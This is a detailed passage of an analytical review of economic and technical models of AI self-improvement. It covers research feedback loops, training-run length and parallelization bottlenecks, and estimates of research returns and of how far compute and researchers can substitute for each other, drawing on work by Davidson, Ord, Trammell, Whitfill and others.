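In the earlier case of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2, where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both are 2, A is 1. If AI can improve only the second process, a tenfold gain raises A2 to 20 but A only to 1.82, because 1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55. A stays below 2 however large A2 becomes.

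This weakens the feedback loop long before A gets near 2. At the start, a 1% gain in A2 raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. Further work on the second process then barely increases the next AI system's capability, so that system adds little to research and the growth spurt ends.

Even strong feedback may not last long in this set-up. If a 1% gain in A2 initially increases the yearly improvement in A2 by 3.4%, with 3 of those 3.4 percentage points coming through more capable AI, the feedback is far above the threshold. Yet if the rest of the loop stayed as strong, overall efficiency would stop accelerating once A2 had a little more than tripled, when A had reached only about 1.5. Real companies would also have people working on the first process, and the acceleration could continue if AI learned to help them soon enough.

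A growth spurt can also end because AI is improving something that has limited room for improvement. For example, if kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, already use half of the chip's capacity, better ones can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new network structures, where a convincing test takes a lot of resources.

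Training compute could be a bottleneck of a different kind. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. They consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A, the quality of the algorithms, or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the company lacks the chips to take advantage of the better algorithms.

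The real relationship is less extreme, and the bias towards large runs may partly reflect where researchers looked. They had more chips every year and good reason to find methods that used them. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to make small training runs more effective. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement might still be possible on fixed compute, but only if research shifts in this direction.

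### Narrow and broad capabilities

The baseline model treats capability as one number, so it assumes that a system that gets better at AI research gets equally better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which a system needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how much it contributes to the economy. In this version, only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop.

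Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad capability. Improving an algorithm is a well-defined task with a score, and computers already outperform people at many such tasks. But running a business or treating patients may depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace. In the model, broad capability accelerates only if the feedback loop is strong enough to offset any weakening of the link between algorithms and broad capability.

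Such an acceleration would probably reach other fields where results are easy to verify. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it could bring solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress in messier areas remains slow. They consider this uneven progress more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every field.

Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress. A system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn new skills from very little data, or how to keep learning while in use. The model can represent this as a sudden strengthening of the link between algorithms and broad capability, but it provides no estimate of how likely this is. Conversely, if AI research needs major new ideas and AI is good only at optimization, the gains would be narrow even within AI research, which could weaken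 the feedback loop itself.

### Feedback through chips and the economy

The models so far hold the stock of chips constant. But a more capable AI system earns its developer more money, which pays for more chips and data. The same happens on a larger scale if AI raises output across the economy. These economic loops can add enough feedback to produce acceleration when the software loop alone is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calculation, partly because they expect the larger ones to work more slowly.

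*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general theory that Cunningham and colleagues build on. Its model is a network of sectors in which research in one can make research in another more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for further research in every sector. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

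In the model, explosive growth takes surprisingly little automation. If AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating hardware research has an especially large effect, because diminishing returns there have historically been much weaker than in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In one simulation, with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, the model's output becomes infinite within six years.

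These figures depend on the assumption that an abundance of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another (an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1). If AI performs 13% of tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by about 2.5, and a millionfold increase by 6. The gains get smaller, but more AI labour always raises output, however scarce human work becomes.

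Growth is very different when tasks are harder to substitute for each other. If the time that each task takes adds up, as in Amdahl's law, infinitely fast AI on 13% of the work raises output by less than a sixth, and output cannot rise further without more automation. Additional AI workers would then contribute less and less, and the growth they caused would fade, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column published in summer 2026. They describe such bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI and call the 13% result "a statement about possibility".

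Jones, who devised the 1995 equation, stresses these bottlenecks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and calls them weak links. He notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

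Davidson and colleagues reply that new automation can offset the effect of bottlenecks if it comes fast enough. In the Amdahl example, output can at most double when half the work is automated, but it can rise up to tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, so the limit rises as AI takes over new tasks. Much of the disagreement between a 13% threshold and "the vast majority" therefore depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks it cannot yet do, which both models take as an input.

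*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of compute. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do new kinds of work. Simpler models include only the size of the workforce. Taken literally, they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible.

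A model that includes only efficiency gains could also be too pessimistic. Ord calls the predicted result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. The two criticisms are compatible, since a larger workforce of the same quality may soon get stuck on tasks it cannot do, while a workforce that gains new abilities could do better than its size or running costs would suggest.

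The chip loops are slower than the software loop but might be more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* put the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These numbers are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. A loop that depends on factories could be well above the threshold for acceleration and still take years to complete a round.

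### Why acceleration need not run away

The infinite output in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues is a common feature of growth models. In the simplest models, the yearly improvement in A is proportional to A raised to some power. If the power is 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly higher, A becomes infinite on a definite date, which Ord calls singular growth. These models assume that each improvement helps research immediately, and Ord shows that singular growth is much harder to achieve once a model includes a delay.

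In practice, each round of the loop takes time, because someone has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls this the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is always finite, however fast it grows.

Ord discusses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows what singular growth requires. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed is infinite.

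If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because building and testing new machines takes that long, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. Growth no longer accelerates, but it is far faster than at the start.

Ord proves that for growth to be singular, generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. Shrinking the generation time matters far more than increasing the gain per round. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and even enormous gains in each round do not produce a singularity. If it takes slightly less, 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to A in the nth round is enough to produce one.

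Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but such changes cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all these times considerably without eliminating them.

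Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It would start as exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can fall no further. Finally, it would level off near some ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of intelligence, but AI could also level off much lower because of its training data, the type of chip or the type of algorithm it uses. A growth model with smooth diminishing returns has no ceiling, so it can't be used to predict where one would be.

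The threshold of Cunningham and colleagues still holds despite this argument, because it determines whether progress is accelerating now, and they too expect the elasticities to change. Ord's results are about where an acceleration leads, and they offer limited reassurance. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

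### Telling the difference from outside

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently arrived at a similar threshold using methods from the study of stability rather than growth economics. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the gain in research productivity that a better AI system could bring, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if this number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

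In Burtsev's basic model, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because it accelerates the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas by the same factor. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look like one that has not. Long development cycles also limit how fast amplification can happen. With a reproduction number of 2 and a one-year cycle, the effect of an improvement can at most double each year, even with unlimited researchers.

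His model also covers several companies that learn from each other. Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, too low to sustain an acceleration. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate for a single company, such as the 9% for Anthropic, could miss this effect. Burtsev also considers a research paradigm with a finite limit. Research becomes harder as the limit approaches, so amplification within that paradigm eventually ends.

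A measurement above the threshold would be important evidence of acceleration, but Ord shows that it could not establish where the acceleration would lead. Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, and measurements cover only a short stretch of it. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, ability would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite, even though under many economic models the first few months would look like the start of singular growth.

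The choice of measure can also create or hide an acceleration. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues likewise define capability as the exponential of ECI, so a steady gain of ten points a year counts as steady exponential growth, and acceleration means gaining more points each year than the year before.

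Another common measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task an AI system can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Ord points out that the time horizon could become infinite just because a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at coming up with new ideas.

Outsiders currently lack the most important numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They would also like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, but recognise that this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest would be to ask research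 managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ord suggests that frontier companies might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

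## How the time needed for experiments and training limits progress

Ord's point about generation time depends on each round of AI research having some minimum length. One reason to expect a minimum is that researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose a company wants to run ten experiments that take a week each. With enough chips to run them all at once, it can finish in one week if the experiments are independent. But if each builds on the last, they take ten weeks, no matter how many people or AI agents work on them.

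Crash programmes spend heavily to try to speed up research. According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a Manhattan Project for human-level AI would be feasible, this works best when researchers can pursue several approaches at once and get prompt feedback. Extra investment helps much less when problems must be solved one after another, or when a solution requires lengthy training in real time.

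A training run changes the network's settings in many small steps, each starting from the settings that the previous step produced. More chips allow the network to process more text in each step, but the steps must still run one after another.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months, including a three-month training run. If AI makes everything except the run ten times faster, the other nine months shrink to 0.9. The generation then takes 3.9 months, a speed-up of about 3.1 times. Making the same work a hundred times faster saves less than another month, for a speed-up of about 3.9 times. The overall speed-up can never exceed 4 times, because the run still takes three months. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls this kind of limit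 a hard upper bound on what parallel computing can achieve.

The example assumes that the company does one thing at a time. In practice, its researchers keep working while a model trains, and it can start a new run before the old one ends, so it could release models more often than every 3.9 months. But overlapping runs shorten the feedback loop less than they shorten the time between releases, because a model contributes little to research until most of its training is over, and an idea that researchers have in the second week of a run may have to wait for the next run.

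Growth can still be fast when the development cycle has a fixed length. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement could grow up to 16-fold in a year if the reproduction number were 2 and each cycle lasted three months. The three-month run in the example would prevent an explosion within weeks, but it would still allow a very large change within two years.

### How many researchers can work at once

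The growth models in the previous section include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still allow progress to be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

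Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, developed the theory in a companion paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. It adds an input called parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include Anthropic's agent teams and an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Effective research effort then equals the raw supply of researchers and equipment or the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller.

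Suppose a company has a million AI researchers, but its tools can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy. Adding another million researchers would not help, but better tools that could keep 20,000 busy would double the effective effort.

What happens next depends on how fast this ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, but later.
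- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year. If the number of AI researchers began to grow tenfold a year but the ceiling on effective effort only tripled, effective effort would still triple each year once the company reached the ceiling, and so would efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating, the ceiling would have to keep rising faster than efficiency.

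Trammell gives no estimate of the delay, and describes the speed at which the ceiling rises as an important parameter that "has barely been studied". Past growth rates may be of little use for estimating that speed. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers and equipment, not of ways to use them, so the ceiling would seldom have affected the data much. The historical estimates are still useful if they show that algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, because self-improvement on fixed inputs will then not explode in this model either. If algorithms have improved faster, the outcome is uncertain.

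The assumption of a strict ceiling is a strong one. Real research probably has a softer limit, beyond which another thousand agents would still contribute a little. The theory also deals mainly with the number of researchers. Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by developing better judgement about which experiments to run.

### Why copies duplicate each other's work

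Two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would, whereas in manufacturing a second identical car is as useful as the first.

Parallel research can be valuable, but its returns diminish even without duplication, and it helps much less when agents think alike. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 10% chance of working. Ten independent approaches have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and twenty have an 88% chance. If ten agents all choose the same approach, the chance remains 10%.

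Trammell says the biases of different copies of a model are currently highly correlated, and calls this a severe limitation. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could have the same problem even if each were as smart as Einstein. But developers can change neural networks far more easily than human brains, so Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams.

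AI researchers also have advantages over human researchers in coordination. A new copy doesn't need years of education because it starts with everything its predecessors learned in training, and it can read the same experiment logs. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Raising the number further would then be an ordinary research problem.

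In Trammell's account, progress is also limited by the sequence of computations inside each experiment, which coordination does not shorten. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to finish any one of them sooner. It also cannot avoid the sequence by testing every possible model at once. Even if each internal setting of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

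### How long training runs last

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis covers 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. From one year's models to the next, training time has increased by a factor of about 1.4 since 2020.

Epoch AI expected this trend to end because waiting has benefits too. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date gets more days of training if it starts early, but by starting later it can use better chips and algorithms and get more out of each day. When chips and algorithms together improve at a steady exponential rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g.

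Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, which makes the best length for a training run about 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the existing trend, training runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

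Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute might grow more slowly once runs stop lengthening, unless companies add chips faster. But a limit on run length also stops the feedback loop from getting slower. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress, the best run length falls, because the methods used in a run become outdated sooner. The same formula gives about 4.6 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and about six weeks if their efficiency doubles every month.

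May 2027 is still several months away, and there is little public evidence on whether training runs have continued to lengthen. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that runs can take three months or more, but their source was Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. Companies would provide the missing evidence if they reported their generation times, as Ord proposes.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, using a measure of how well each predicts text from OpenAI's own code. Since February 2026, the measure has improved about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Long training runs have therefore not prevented a sharp acceleration so far. This is consistent with the argument from Amdahl's law, because progress can speed up without shorter runs if each run brings a larger gain.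 But it shows that the number of generations per year is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

### Shorter runs

Developers partly choose how long a training run takes. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs in a month. GPT-4's original run took 90 to 100 days. If one run could use the whole site efficiently, it would finish in little more than a day. Frontier runs still take months because developers have used their extra chips to train larger models.

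If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to reach some level of ability, a company can likewise train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. In the earlier example, shortening the training run from three months to one would cut the time per generation from 3.9 months to 1.9 and raise the overall speed-up from 3.1 times to 6.3 times.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Its author's best guess is that, with AI research fully automated, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole process to run twice as fast, training time must also halve, which uses up a sixth doubling. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of the pace would take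 about 20% longer. Retraining matters most in the scenarios with the most extreme acceleration. If one doubling of software efficiency were enough to double the pace, for example, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

This estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training runs are still long and algorithmic progress is already about ten times faster than it was in 2025. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. The table gives the number of months until the model's software efficiency becomes infinite. In reality, efficiency would reach some other limit instead.

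| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take roughly three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or companies can make large improvements without retraining.

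These are the most specific estimates of the delay, but they come from what Forethought calls a rough research note. They also assume that halving the computation halves the training time. Some training steps must happen in sequence, so this assumption may fail once runs become very short. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could then slow an explosion much more. The estimates also leave out Trammell's ceiling, which could add further delay.

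### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can also improve an existing base model through post-training. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explained in September 2025 that OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI also said GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, so it did not expect post-training to replace larger runs for long.

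Post-training adds its own delays because a model cannot learn from the outcome of a task until its attempts finish. If the task takes eight hours, the model can make thousands of attempts at once, but a hundred rounds, each building on the last, would take more than a month. These delays could become a larger part of the total time as developers train agents on longer projects.

Changes to prompts, tools and the software around a model take effect much sooner than changes that require retraining. Forethought's model of progress without retraining is closest to this case. It assumes that such improvements never run out, which Ord doubts.

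### Learning more from small experiments

Researchers reduce the number of long training runs they need by using short ones to predict the results. They do this with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of small models and extended to larger ones. The AI company Magic used scaling laws to develop the training method in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained models at several scales, each with about ten times the computation of the one before. A model trained with the method matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million.

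On the same chips, a fiftyfold reduction in computation could in principle shorten a 90-day training run to less than two days. Magic instead trained a model with ten times more computation, and plans to continue scaling. Like the OpenAI data, Magic's comparisons measure how well a model predicts text, so they leave out much of what makes a finished model useful.

Small experiments can also mislead. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. A company that tested it only at a small scale might have underestimated it. AI researchers might learn to recognise such cases, but they would need some large runs to check their predictions.

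### Thinking faster between experiments

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, argues that new ideas in AI research come in sequence, so adding more agents does not produce them faster. Faster agents could still produce them sooner, because one that thought 100 times faster than a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days.

The claim that ideas come strictly in sequence is probably too strong, since separate groups can explore different approaches and learn from each other's results. Either way, faster thinking shortens only the time that researchers spend thinking. If a researcher spends one week planning an experiment and three weeks waiting for it to finish, thinking 100 times faster shortens the cycle from four weeks to just over three.

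Faster thinking might still shorten the wait by reducing the number of experiments needed. With the equivalent of months to plan each experiment, an AI doing research could design it to answer several questions at once, or work out some of the answers without a test. Nobody has measured how many experiments careful thought could replace, and the number probably depends on the problem. A mathematical error in a training method may be obvious on paper, but finding out how 20 changes interact in a large model may require an experiment.

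### How to measure the bottleneck

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could hold back AI progress. The arguments for a bottleneck, and most of the arguments that companies could get around it, rest on arithmetic and models.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the fact that any problem gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements.

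One problem Trammell suggests is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models on a version of this contest. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days, and about half of that gain came in the first 24 hours. Prime Intellect compared models rather than group sizes, so its results don't show whether nine agents could have got as far in one day as a single agent did in nearly nine.

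Trammell's companion paper suggests a test that requires fewer resources and uses the history of the same contest. If most past improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence, and a larger workforce would have saved much less time.

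## What past research data say about diminishing returns and experimental compute

Until someone runs tests like these, estimates of how research effort turns into AI progress have to rely on data from past human research. The usual base rate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite it as their evidence that research in fields such as computer hardware has had diminishing returns.

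A feedback loop need not fade even if this finding holds. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Progress accelerates if the next doubling requires only 41% more effort to happen as fast as the last, but slows if it requires four times the effort. The returns to research effort (r) are 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown is r = 1.

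Estimates of r from other fields also need adjusting for AI. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which covers equipment as well as people. An AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would get no extra equipment, so its r would be lower than an estimate based on total spending.

### Estimates of r for AI research

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be high enough for progress to accelerate. But the 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

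Chan and colleagues use the averages for the three fields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the growth equation) to calculate how quickly progress would speed up once AI did all the research. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A), the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A then makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

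In this scenario, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's rate of algorithmic progress, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI researchers are making progress more than ten times faster than today's pace.

The timing depends on both λ and r. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The more important assumptions are that r stays above 1 throughout and that neither compute nor data limits progress.

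The data behind r are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour from publication records in each field, but ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. The true r is higher than Ho and Whitfill's estimate if the research they left out grew more slowly than the research they counted, and lower if it grew faster. They also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

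Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some gains that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimated r too high for a company with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, which would make the estimated r too low.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. If compute has two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, r is just below 1, close to the value Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

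In this second estimate, chips account for most of the growth in research effort. Labour has only a third of the weight, so if only the workforce grew, each doubling would count for a third as much. The same correction lowers the estimates of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Whether the historical record points to acceleration therefore depends largely on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra chips.

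### How well researchers can replace chips

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so with compute fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts only according to its weight, as in the correction by a third.

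Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the model of growth across sectors, uses this function in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to calculate how fast AI progress could get on a fixed stock of chips. The table gives that speed relative to today's, with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
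|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |

Small differences in σ matter a great deal once labour is abundant. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make it only about six times faster. But it is unclear how well an estimate based on factories and their machines applies to AI companies and their chips.

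Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that companies try to get the most research for their money, so a company will buy more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The larger this shift, the more easily the company can replace one with the other.

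The first model has labour and compute as inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes. The second replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

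The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90% while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying 50 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold increase would have kept its compute spending per researcher constant, so σ is above 1, at about 1.7.

Now suppose the company's largest training run has also become 100 times bigger. An experiment of that size costs ten times as much as before, but the number the company can run per researcher has fallen only by half, which makes σ about 0.3. The company seems to need its experiments and to keep paying for them as they get more expensive.

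Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result. This is a reason to take the second model seriously, but its data are worse. They had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

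As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments that a company could run is constant by assumption. The second model is meant to measure how that number responds to prices, so the assumption partly builds in a response near zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. The ratio is also uncertain. The estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 implies that they used nine times as much compute as the final training runs, although the two figures may define training differently.

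The first result is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their findings as qualitatively similar in every check, and σ stays well above 1 when they use only DeepMind's data or leave out 2024. But when they calculate the price of compute differently, σ falls to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether labour and compute are substitutes. The data cover only four companies and include many guesses, so the study can't establish which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues call its findings inconclusive.

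In Whitfill and Wu's theoretical model, the conditions for an intelligence explosion on fixed chips depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes further discoveries easier, in which case a constant number of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

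### The case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson's most important argument is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs, AI researchers and experiments, therefore grow during a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest case, the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher, so neither input limits the other. The condition for acceleration is then again that r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

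This works only if experiments can stay at the same level of capability. If an experiment must use, for example, 1% of the compute in the largest training run to be informative, better algorithms do not let a company run more experiments. They make the experiment and the largest run more powerful by the same proportion, and the compute for one such run is still enough for only 100 experiments. A company could get around this by keeping its best model at the same level of capability for a while and learning to train it with less and less compute, but it would have to hope that the same methods worked for a better model.

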